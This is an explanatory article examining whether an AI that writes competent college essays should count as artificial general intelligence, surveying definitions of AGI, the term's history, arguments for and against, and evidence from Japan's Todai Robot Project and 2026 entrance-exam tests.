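# Whether an AI that writes a competent college essay should count as artificial general intelligence

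## The question and its background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and which humans the AI should be compared with. The disagreement has become more pressing because AI systems now write school and university essays that earn good marks. If writing such an essay competently is enough to count as AGI, then AGI is already here or very near.

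Every definition of AGI sets a bar, the least a system must do to count. The essay bar requires only a competent student essay. Without an agreed bar, announcements about AGI are hard to interpret. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, the company said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* that month, notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. OpenAI's leaders also differed. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the company's chief executive said OpenAI was not quite there, and about a week later its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The article also reports that, at around the same time, the chief research officer put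 the company 80% of the way.

### Two readings of one conditional

The argument's first premise is that any system that writes a competent student essay is AGI, and its second is that some present systems write such essays. The conclusion is that some present systems are AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. A reader who is sure that AGI has not arrived, but grants that the essays are competent, has to reject the opening premise that such an essay is enough for AGI. Logicians call the first inference modus ponens and the second modus tollens. Both readers can sincerely say that if a competent essay is enough for AGI, then AGI is here, but the second takes this as a reason to reject the definition.

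What divides them is which claim they trusted more to begin with, and the conditional cannot settle that. Someone who wants to persuade the doubter needs a reason for the essay bar that would have seemed good before any machine met it. Someone who wants to persuade the believer needs to show that essay-writing systems lack something that the word "general" ought to cover. (There is also a way out for people who dislike both conclusions, which is to deny that the essays are as good as their marks.)

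Few writers base the whole case for AGI on schoolwork. Mfon Akpan (2024) comes fairly close in *Have We Reached AGI?*, which compares the scores of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on educational tests with the average schooling and literacy of Americans. The models came out well ahead on undergraduate knowledge and advanced reading comprehension. Akpan took this as substantial progress toward AGI but did not conclude that they had reached it, arguing that true AGI calls for broader tests of cognition.

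People had the same argument about chess decades ago, and chess turned out to be the wrong test. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence." *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes both and points out that machines had by then outplayed the best humans for about 15 years, while AGI was apparently still decades away.

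Such retreats annoy people who build AI. Teaching slides from the University of Illinois quote the historian Pamela McCorduck on critics who greeted each new success with "that's not thinking," and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a formal test battery, describes the term as a constantly moving goalpost. The complaint is fair against anyone who changes the bar only because a machine has cleared it, but it is less fair in the case of chess. As MIRI notes, Newell and colleagues warned in 1958, long before machines won, that there might be a trick to the game, some device that would play superbly but teach us little about human thought, much as a wheel outdoes a leg without resembling one. It therefore matters whether anybody doubted the essay bar, or something like it, before machines could write.

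### Language models, level and generality

The systems that write the essays are large language models. Developers start with a large collection of text and a program that contains a very large number of adjustable values. Given a passage from the text, the program assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. When a student pastes in an assignment, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the essay is finished.

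Musser explains that predicting the next word may be more than a small skill, because doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. The next word in a paragraph about the causes of a war, for example, depends on what caused the war. Current models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Whether such a system is "generally" intelligent depends on its level and its generality, which people often confuse. Level is how well a system does a task compared with some group of people. Generality is how many different kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level because it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone, but it can't write a paragraph. Early language models could continue a recipe, a news report or a piece of computer code, but usually did so badly. Musser uses these examples to argue that the two dimensions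 are independent, and complains that recent discussion conflates generality with superhuman ability. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed the "Levels of AGI" framework, which similarly distinguishes between what *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes as depth and breadth.

The essay standard sets a level of performance, roughly that of a passing student, but it is less clear how much generality it requires. A program that could write only about *Macbeth* would clearly be narrow. One that could write essays for any university department would cover many subjects, but it would still produce only prose. It would count as general if generality is measured by the range of subjects, but not if it is measured by the range of activities.

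Generality could mean the number of things a system can already do or its ability to take up new ones. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, chose the second meaning in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He called language models "closed-scope" because their range, though broader than any single person's, stays within the kinds of task already exemplified on the internet, whereas humans keep inventing tasks that nobody knew how to do a century earlier. Goertzel was judging the models of mid-2023, but his distinction is still useful for judging later ones, and the student essay is a kind of task with a great many examples online.

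### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems need not be conscious. A machine that wrote fine essays but could not run a mine would fall well short of this definition.

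Hardly anyone noticed that earlier use of the phrase, which came into circulation separately around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI." Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the title was too provocative, so he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence." Peter Voss was already using the abbreviation that August in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), his chapter for the book, where he described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything." Goertzel preferred the new phrase to "strong AI" partly because "strong AI" implied that everyone else's work was "weak," and partly because philosophers already used that term for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new phrase also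 echoed the "g factor," the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

The people who took up the term "artificial general intelligence" wanted to get away from narrow AI. Their standard example of it was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial human reprogramming. In an early description of AGI, reproduced in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Goertzel instead asked for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

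They also wanted collaborators and funding. In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel says a main goal was to make it easier to attract both to his own projects. A 2006 workshop then showed him how many researchers had been hiding an interest in human-level AI to protect their reputations. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term AGI was "a pejorative" because it implied that researchers on narrower problems were wasting their time. She points out that work on some of those problems later helped the whole field.

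None of these founders proposed writing a competent college essay as the threshold for AGI, and their definitions strongly emphasize learning new things. This counts somewhat against the claim that AGI has arrived, but it isn't decisive, because the founders never agreed on a precise definition and a term's meaning can reasonably change in twenty years.

### Composition as a test of thought

Written composition was a test of machine thought well before anyone used the term "AGI." In a 1949 lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man," the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson thus doubted that composition alone was a sufficient test before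 any machine could pass it.

Alan Turing answered Jefferson in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence," the paper that proposed judging machines by typed conversation. Turing argued that if feeling is the requirement, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and by the same standard nobody can be sure that other people think. In practice we politely assume they do. He proposed an oral examination instead. Suppose a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. If the machine kept answering that well under further questions, Turing thought, Jefferson would no longer call it an easy contrivance.

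Turing dropped the demand for feeling but still required the author to be able to defend the finished text. He did not make composition compulsory. In the sample conversation in his paper, partly reproduced in the University of Illinois slides, the questioner asks for a sonnet and the respondent declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. The respondent then takes half a minute to answer an addition problem, gets it wrong by 100, and goes on to find a checkmate. The questions cover quite different kinds of task, and refusing one of them does not count against the respondent.

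Goertzel's own proposal is much closer to the student essay. In 2012, in a passage that MIRI quotes, he said he would grant that we had created AGI when a robot could enroll in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. MIRI listed this third among four tests that seem to get harder: holding a half-hour conversation that fools half the judges, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, getting a degree, and doing the jobs that people are paid for.

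A degree requires far more than an essay. An American bachelor's degree usually takes about forty courses over four years, with examinations, problem sets, laboratory work and seminars as well as essays. The student has to learn new material each term and still be able to use it two years later. With a single essay, a person can choose the assignment, give it to the model and submit the result, but Goertzel's robot would have to manage all of that itself. In 2017 a robot called Bina48 did a small part of this, with a good deal of help. According to Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017), it took a 16-week course in the philosophy of love alongside 31 human classmates and received a grade of "superior quality," after the instructor had worked with its developers to get it ready.

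The gap between writing an essay and earning a degree may be narrower now, at least in theory. Hollis Robbins, in *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, argues that AI can already enroll, complete the work and earn the whole degree, and sketches a hypothetical case in which a model does so under an invented persona with a plausible school record. If Robbins is right, an online degree consists largely of many written assignments, and much of the difficulty in Goertzel's test came from requiring a robot to attend classes in person.

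In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) judged that tests for full human-level AGI, such as graduating from university, may be relatively straightforward, while measures of partial progress remain controversial. An essay is only part of a degree, and when machines began to write competent essays, nobody had settled how much that should count. People now give four main answers. Some hold that a competent essay is enough, because writing on any subject a teacher sets already requires the breadth that "general" was meant to describe. Others think a model can write good essays without general intelligence, much as Deep Blue played good chess without it. A third group holds that AGI requires much more than an essay, whatever the essay may show about the model that wrote it. A fourth sees no line worth drawing, since machine abilities arrive unevenly and by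 degrees, and any bar will be partly arbitrary.

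## The view that a competent essay is enough

The people who come closest to this view base their argument on the abilities of language models as a whole, of which essay writing is only one. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models invent citations and court cases, show biases and make mistakes in simple arithmetic, but argued that a system can have all these faults and still be general.

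Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slower and less reliable than any modern computer and had less memory, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a range that earlier calculating machines lacked. People now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer for that reason, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way. They think that fixing every flaw, including the ones humans share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

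Older AI programs each did one job. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and SYSTRAN translated text. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models are general in five ways: they cover any topic that people have written about online, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sound as well as text, handle dozens of languages, and take instructions. Their argument depends mostly on the last of these, which researchers call in-context learning. The model picks up a task from the request itself, with no further training. For example, a user might explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate," and ask for more. No engineer prepared the model for that task, so if it succeeds, its range extends to whatever people can describe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that such models are competent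 at nearly any information task that people can do, can pose and answer in words, and can score.

The novelist Robin Sloan made much the same case in January 2026, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan argues that developers trained language models for a particular purpose, as they had every earlier landmark system, but to everyone's surprise got something general.

By 2026 Agüera y Arcas was making a stronger claim. He told Musser that we got AGI "when we started to have language," and suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that any system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The term echoes theoretical computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a method that solves it can solve them all. Musser points out that language does not have this role in people,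 since brain damage can take away someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do math, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, so the range of things one can ask them to do is open-ended.

Applied to schoolwork, the argument is roughly that a teacher can set an essay on any subject, so a system that writes a competent one whatever the assignment has to know something about nearly everything. It also has to choose a claim, put the reasons for it in a sensible order, deal with evidence against it and stay on the subject for several pages. On this view, a system that can do this for both the causes of the First World War and the ethics of organ markets has abilities that are not tied to either subject, so it is general. If its essays earn a C, its general abilities are mediocre,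 as many people's are.

The words "whatever the assignment" matter because one good essay on *Macbeth* would show very little. No well-known writer appears to have named the student essay as sufficient for AGI. The essay standard is better understood as an extreme version of the view that language models are already general, the version that requires the least evidence that could establish it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig might well refuse to go that far. They want a scorecard with many dimensions, and they warn readers against the temptation to confuse fluency with intelligence. They call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect," after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

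### The argument from the ordinary person

Most adults are generally intelligent if anybody is, and many of them could not write a good college essay. It seems odd to deny general intelligence to a machine that does better than they would. *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this kind of argument from test scores. AI had scored at the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and slightly below average on an IQ test, so the post concludes that it had passed average human intelligence. Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI made a similar claim in December 2024. Kazemi conceded that the company's models were not better than every human at every task, but thought they were "better than most humans at most tasks," and that this was AGI. In *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), the neurologist Steven Novella grants that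 the claim is somewhat reasonable under Kazemi's definition.

A more careful version of this view appeared in an invited comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start by informally defining it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then drop requirements that no human meets. In Erika Johnson's account of the comment for the University of California, Chen says it is a misconception that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, since "no individual human can do that." By the same reasoning, the four do not require a system to work like a brain or to surpass people.

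Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because hardly any human achieves it. They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had met the first two. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they add that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence." A competent student essay would presumably fall between the first tier and the second. They also write that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates, so their argument does not support treating an essay alone as sufficient.

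The ordinary-person argument works well against critics who expect a machine to be perfect or to master every field, but it doesn't show that writing a competent essay is sufficient for general intelligence. If many generally intelligent people can't write a good essay, it follows only that writing one isn't necessary. Most people also can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. A pocket calculator can multiply them, yet Chen and colleagues themselves say that a calculator lacks general intelligence. To treat essays differently from multiplication, one needs a reason to think that a machine must use general abilities to write them, which brings us back to the argument from language.

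Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that when a person passes a well-made law or medical exam, we assume that the person can also handle a range of related questions, besides having the broad competence that people have anyway. This assumption is less safe with a model, because developers may have tuned it narrowly to the kinds of question on the exam. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, makes a related point about the *Nature* comment. A shopper can tell at a glance that something in a grocery store is fruit, but should look harder after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin thinks that knowing an answer came from an unaided human is proper evidence about what lies behind it, not a bias. Chen and colleagues could reply that they did look harder, at olympiad problems and much else, but someone who relies on the essay alone could not.

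Ordinary people can also do many things besides write. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines with the general intelligence of an average human being, and his examples, repeated in Scientific American, included greasing a car and playing office politics as well as reading Shakespeare. In 2013 MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" made by bolting together the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, and MIRI observed that individual humans are also terrible or mediocre at most things. MIRI still denied that the Kludge AI would have general intelligence, because it might not be able to apply what it learned in one area to another. On this account, a person who writes badly counts as generally intelligent because of what they could learn to do, which a list of current skills doesn't show, whether or not it includes essays.

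### Whether sceptics moved the goalposts

People who believe that AGI is here often say that the sceptics would have agreed with them twenty years ago. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarizes the technology writer Deni Ellis Béchard's argument that someone from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman, and that it barely made the news when a model passed the Turing test. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Béchard adds that human abilities are uneven too, and that if we keep moving the targets, we may hardly recognize the intelligence that arrives.

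*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, judges current models by what its author remembers expecting of AGI. The author, who has been discussing AGI for some 25 years, says that if asked in 2018 what it would be capable of, they would probably have listed four abilities: to think, to plan, to achieve goals, and to be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can. By that standard, the post concludes, the models of early 2026 were a "minimum viable AGI." One can check such memories against what people wrote at the time.

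Most of the written definitions are harder to meet than this. Goertzel (2007) was still asking for self-reflection and creative learning, and in the same year Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test," which a machine passes only if it has at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, and MIRI leaned toward this one in 2013. Attempting most human tasks is a good deal easier than doing a job well enough to replace the person who holds it. (In-context learning does go some way toward meeting the demand that a system learn new things. But that helps the case for language models more than the case for essays, since an essay is a thoroughly familiar kind of task.)

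The charge is stronger against people who named a specific test. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) listed the Turing test by text chat and passing university among some fairly obvious candidates for testing the final achievement of human-level AGI. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego reported that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which according to Johnson was much more often than they picked the actual humans. Anyone who regarded text chat as a final test in 2011 and now dismisses it should explain what changed. However, text chat alone would not satisfy the version of the test that MIRI described in 2013, which also required the program to interpret sound and images.

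The closest early proposal involving schoolwork is Goertzel (2008). *AGI Intelligence Testing* proposed "Online School Tests," which would measure how well AI systems succeeded in existing online education. Goertzel treated success in these courses as a sign of progress toward human-level AGI, so a critic who does not count a good essay as achieving AGI has not changed Goertzel's standard.

Sceptics make the same accusation in return. The hosts of the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim a maze of hype and moving goalposts. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a 2026 reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that recent claims of success depend on redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments,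 including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years until others weakened it to good scores on fixed sets of tasks.

Both accusations assume that AGI once had a fixed definition. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes three AI researchers who were asked when human-level AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main American society, said the question was unanswerable because he did not consider the notion meaningful. William Uther and Alan Bundy replied that the concept was not well defined or well formed. MIRI itself expected to choose a new working definition sometime in the following twenty years, as AGI drew nearer. Since it announced this in advance, changing the definition would hardly be cheating.

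Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that early definitions often mention flexibility and new learning, but they seem to overstate how settled the old meaning was. The field as a whole never had an agreed test to retreat from, although some people may have retreated from particular tests, and it is fair to hold them to what they said.

### From any topic to any task

The argument that a competent essay is enough is weakest when it moves from "any topic" to "any task," because a system that can write about brake repair can't necessarily repair a brake. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their own claim to information tasks that people can pose, answer in words, and score, and even among those tasks the essay is only one of many formats.

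An early user of ChatGPT ran a small test of this and described it in a reply to the post about 2022. The user asked for three explanations for a silly dad who would follow instructions exactly and misread anything vague. ChatGPT explained well how to make a peanut butter sandwich. Its explanation of how to add 237 and 465 was garbled and contained errors on every attempt, and its instructions for starting a load of laundry were all generalities and never mentioned opening the machine. The same model could write a passable school essay on the history of arithmetic. Current models add such numbers without trouble, so the failure is not evidence against them, but it shows that a system can write about a subject and still fail at an easy task within it.

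That is a problem for the claim that language is AGI-complete, because if the claim holds strictly, a system that has language should also be able to do the sum. Agüera y Arcas could reasonably say that the ChatGPT of 2022 had not fully mastered language. But then mastering language takes more than writing a competent essay, and the essay is too low a bar even for someone who accepts the claim. Or he could point to tools, since today's models can hand a sum to another program. In that case the generality belongs to the model and its tools together, and one would want evidence that the system can choose the right tool and use it properly, which an essay written from memory does not provide.

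Physical tasks raise a further problem. *AGI is Here* admits that the models cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but blames the software and equipment around them and confidently predicts that a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics would fix it. A comment by Chen and colleagues argues that bodily abilities are irrelevant, since Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Two readers at Daily Nous objected. Daniel Story noted that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then treats the demand for a body as a bias in favor of humans. Will Conner replied that Hawking did have a body, and was also an agent with his own goals, which the comment concedes that present models do not form independently.

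People who think a competent essay is enough can avoid the dispute about bodies by counting only intellectual tasks, as many definitions of AGI do. But those tasks also include learning an unfamiliar subject over several months, running a project whose aims change halfway through, and noticing a problem that nobody has posed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's conditions exclude the last of these, because they apply only to tasks that someone has already put into words. An essay assignment also excludes it, because the teacher supplies the question.

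## The view that good essays can be written without general intelligence

Anyone who doubts that a competent essay is enough for AGI has to explain how a system without general intelligence could write one. The economist Robin Hanson suggested an explanation in *Better Babblers*, a 2017 blog post written when language models were still very poor writers.

Hanson treats writing as knowledge of which words go with which, and sorts this knowledge into "orders" of correlation. The lowest order is how common each word is. The next orders are which word tends to follow another, which word fits after a given pair, and so on. The same applies to larger units, such as what sort of sentence should follow a given sort of sentence. A program can learn the low orders by counting words in a large collection of text. But much of what an expert knows is of very high order and depends on "deep" structures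 of concepts, which a count of neighboring words won't capture.

Hanson had been marking student essays for eighteen years and thought that the median student learned mostly low-order correlations. Such students know a subject's vocabulary, which terms go together, and which combinations sound favorable. Hanson reports that most students answer an exam question wrongly when the usual associations suggest a different answer from the concepts. If frost ruined the coffee crop and the price went up, for example, a student who had learned that high prices go with high demand might write that demand for coffee had risen, when people want coffee as much as before but buy less of it.

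Hanson called this style "babbling" and found it in polite conversation and inspirational talks as well as in essays. He expected machines to get gradually better at it and to imitate low-quality student essays, so that schools would have to try harder to stop students from using the machines. He also thought that the machine learning of the time fell far short of human proficiency wherever deep structure mattered. If that is still true, today's essay-writing AI systems have only improved at babbling.

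Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* took up Hanson's idea in February 2019, just after OpenAI published samples from its language model GPT-2. One sample was a homework assignment on the American Civil War, which Constantin thought read like a real C student's paper. When she skimmed the samples, all of them looked normal. When she concentrated, she found that a species of unicorn had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that scientists had taken President Kennedy's brain tissue from his chest. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when asked to look. OpenAI had picked the best samples, so they made the model look better than it was, but an inattentive reader could still miss their errors.

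Constantin told one of her readers that people who write without concentrating are probably doing something very similar to what a bot does. If so, writing or marking a passable essay may take little thought.

Some of her readers were not convinced. One found GPT-2's text incoherent in a way that is rare even online. Another argued that people do build deep structures, mostly informal ones, and that students "wing it" in technical subjects because they judge, perhaps correctly, that real understanding isn't worth the effort. On that account, a student who babbles in an essay may be capable of much better work.

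The argument from babbling also applies to essays written by people. If the median student writes by association, a C paper is poor evidence of understanding whoever wrote it, and it would be unfair to fault a machine for writing as students do. People still consider the students generally intelligent because they can do so much besides write. A machine's defenders can point to other abilities too, but then their case rests on those abilities rather than on the essay.

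### An essay made from textbook sentences

Hanson and Constantin relied on their impressions of texts. Japan's Todai Robot Project, which ran mock exams from 2013 to 2016, produced an essay-writing program whose builders could describe every step it took. ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo.) The mathematician Noriko Arai started the project at the National Institute of Informatics in 2011, using entrance exams as a stand-in for white-collar work. She explains in Highlighting Japan's *Driving the Robotics Age* (2016) that the real aim was to show the public what AI can and cannot do, and how much of that work it might take over.

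Applicants to the University of Tokyo first take a national multiple-choice test and then the university's own written papers. The world history paper includes one long essay. For a typical question, applicants must explain how new means of transportation and communication prompted the colonization of Asia and Africa and strengthened local nationalism, using nine listed terms, including the Suez Canal, Morse code and Gandhi.

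The program described in *FelisCatusZero* (Sakamoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2017) answered such questions by first extracting the required terms, the length limit and the historical period. It then searched four high school textbooks and a glossary for passages containing any of the terms, grouped the sentences it found by term, and scored each sentence for how well it belonged in the answer. It combined one sentence from each group, put them in order of date, discarded any combination that was too long, and returned the one with the highest total score. When a question listed no terms, an earlier version, described in *Forst* (Sakamoto, Ishioroshi and colleagues), ran its short-answer module on the question and used the best-scoring answers as terms. Neither version formed a claim or worked out how one event led to another.

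阪本, 髙田 and 石下 (2017), in *世界史* ("World History"), print a complete essay written by a program. The question was about politics and religion along the overland trade routes between Western Europe and China from the fourth century to the early seventh. The essay opens with Western Europe in the time of Charlemagne, who became king in 768, after the period in question. It gives the distance from Mecca to Medina, apparently because that sentence contains the required term "Hejaz," and it says twice that the emperor Constantine legalized Christianity in 313. Two sentences about Persia don't name it, and one of them directly follows a sentence about the Chinese monk Faxian, so a reader who didn't know the history might think Faxian had made Zoroastrianism a state religion. Asked in the short-answer part for the father of the first emperor of Wei, the program named the emperor himself.

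People often describe these essays as longer than they were. In a 2017 talk, Arai said that the robot was writing a 600-word essay on maritime trade in the 17th century (transcribed in HOPE English's *Can a robot pass a university entrance exam*). The limit was in Japanese characters, not words. *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), the National Institute of Informatics' official announcement of the results, gives it as 600 characters for the 2015 mock exam and 540 for the 2016 one. Sakamoto and colleagues treat 550 characters as equal to 225 English words, so 600 characters is about 245 words, or roughly one double-spaced page.

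Arai also said that the robot wrote a better essay than most of the students. That depends on the exam. Sakamoto and colleagues list four trials, each with one question from a mock exam and a history expert as marker:

| Trial | Program's mark | Students' average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7.3 | 28 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.2 | 20 |

The program beat the average twice and fell below it twice. In the first trial, a formatting error kept it from reading the period in the question. The second trial, from 2015, fits Arai's description best, since the program earned more than twice the average mark. But that was only about a third of the available marks, and its best result was half. The program's essays were weak, and so were the student essays they sometimes outscored, on an exam that candidates found extremely hard. The students also had to write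 from memory, whereas the program had the textbooks.

The project's best-known result is the robot's score of 525 out of 950 on a 2016 mock of the national multiple-choice test, which had no essay. Arai put this in the top 20 percent of candidates. The official standard score of 57.1 (average 50, standard deviation 10) suggests the top 24 percent if the scores followed a bell curve. The result implied at least an 80 percent chance of admission to some course at 535 of Japan's 756 universities, though not to the University of Tokyo. Press reports later confused the multiple-choice test with the essay exam. Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017), for example, said the robot had beaten 80 percent of students on an exam that included a 600-word essay.

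Arai told her audience that she was alarmed because an "unintelligent machine" had outperformed so many children. She later gave thousands of school students easy multiple-choice questions about sentences from their own textbooks. A third of junior high school students got one question wrong even though the answer was in the sentence they had just read. Arai concluded that most students cram knowledge without understanding it, and that machines can do the same.

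This is firmer support for Hanson's suspicion about students than a professor's memory of marking, although failing to read a sentence carefully doesn't mean understanding nothing. The evidence about essays is more limited. The Todai program shows that software that doesn't understand an argument can sometimes beat the average candidate at a short answer built around prescribed terms. A college essay of several pages leaves much less room for copied sentences, because the writer has to choose a claim and defend it. The program's builders thought that it needed better structure as well as more accurate retrieval.

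### Many programs under one name

The Todai Robot was a collection of separate programs, not a single system that had learned several subjects. Fujitsu (2016), one of the companies involved, explains that different teams worked on mathematics and physics. The mathematics program translated problems into formulas and solved them with computer algebra. It earned 80 out of 120 on the science version of the University of Tokyo mock exam with no human help, but it could not write about history. In physics, people had to convert the text of each problem into a form the program could process. For the multiple-choice history questions, the team entered several thousand pieces of common sense by hand, such as that people can't bring about events after their own deaths. Written history used separate programs for long essays, short essays and one-word answers. For each subject, the National Institute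 of Informatics gave the robot the best team's score.

This patchwork, much like MIRI's imaginary "Kludge AI," is the main reason the Todai case does not settle the question for language models, which do all these tasks with one program. In April 2026, The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reported a test by the Japanese company LifePrompt. The company gave that year's University of Tokyo questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, and cram school teachers marked the answers. The model scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, 50 points above the best human applicant, with full marks in mathematics. The cram school company Nagase had run its own test on the university's written papers in late February, on the days of the exam. According to Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026), models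 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored above 80 percent in both humanities and sciences.

World history was the exception in LifePrompt's test. The model earned 15 out of 60, according to News On Japan's *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Applicants of Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams*, and the company blamed poorly organized written answers, not a lack of knowledge. The Todai Robot had scored 21 out of 60 on the 2015 mock history paper and 16 on the 2016 one. The questions and markers were different, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but a vastly more general system seems to have done no better on this paper than a few programs that searched textbooks. A mark on a history paper, whether high or low, can evidently be a very poor measure of generality.

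Arai herself doubts that the newer systems are very different from the robot. In a 2023 interview on ACM ByteCast, she said that the robot's programs for English and social studies had been very similar to ChatGPT, except that ChatGPT had more data. She believed ChatGPT was trained to produce smooth sentences "without knowing what is right and wrong." She said that mathematics needed clear reasoning, and she thought ChatGPT might pass the University of Tokyo exam if it were combined with the robot's purpose-built mathematics program. An OpenAI model passed without that program in LifePrompt's 2025 test, and its successor got full marks in mathematics a year later.

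The comparison with ChatGPT is also inexact for essays, because the Todai program selected sentences from textbooks. A language model composes new sentences, and it can revise them or answer questions about them afterward, as Turing wanted a sonnet writer to do. Nobody could have asked the Todai program why its essay began with Charlemagne, because it accepted only exam questions in a fixed file format. These differences make a language model much harder to dismiss as a program that only writes essays, but the reasons for not dismissing it are its mathematics, its answers to follow-up questions and the range of its other work, none of which is visible in a finished essay.

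### Intelligence and its simulation

The philosopher Edward Feser makes the much broader objection that no success at a task, however hard, can show that a computer program is intelligent. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) responds to the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, who define general intelligence by the tasks a system can do. Feser thinks this definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry. He compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found gold. The miner may be right, but pyrite would also fit his definition.

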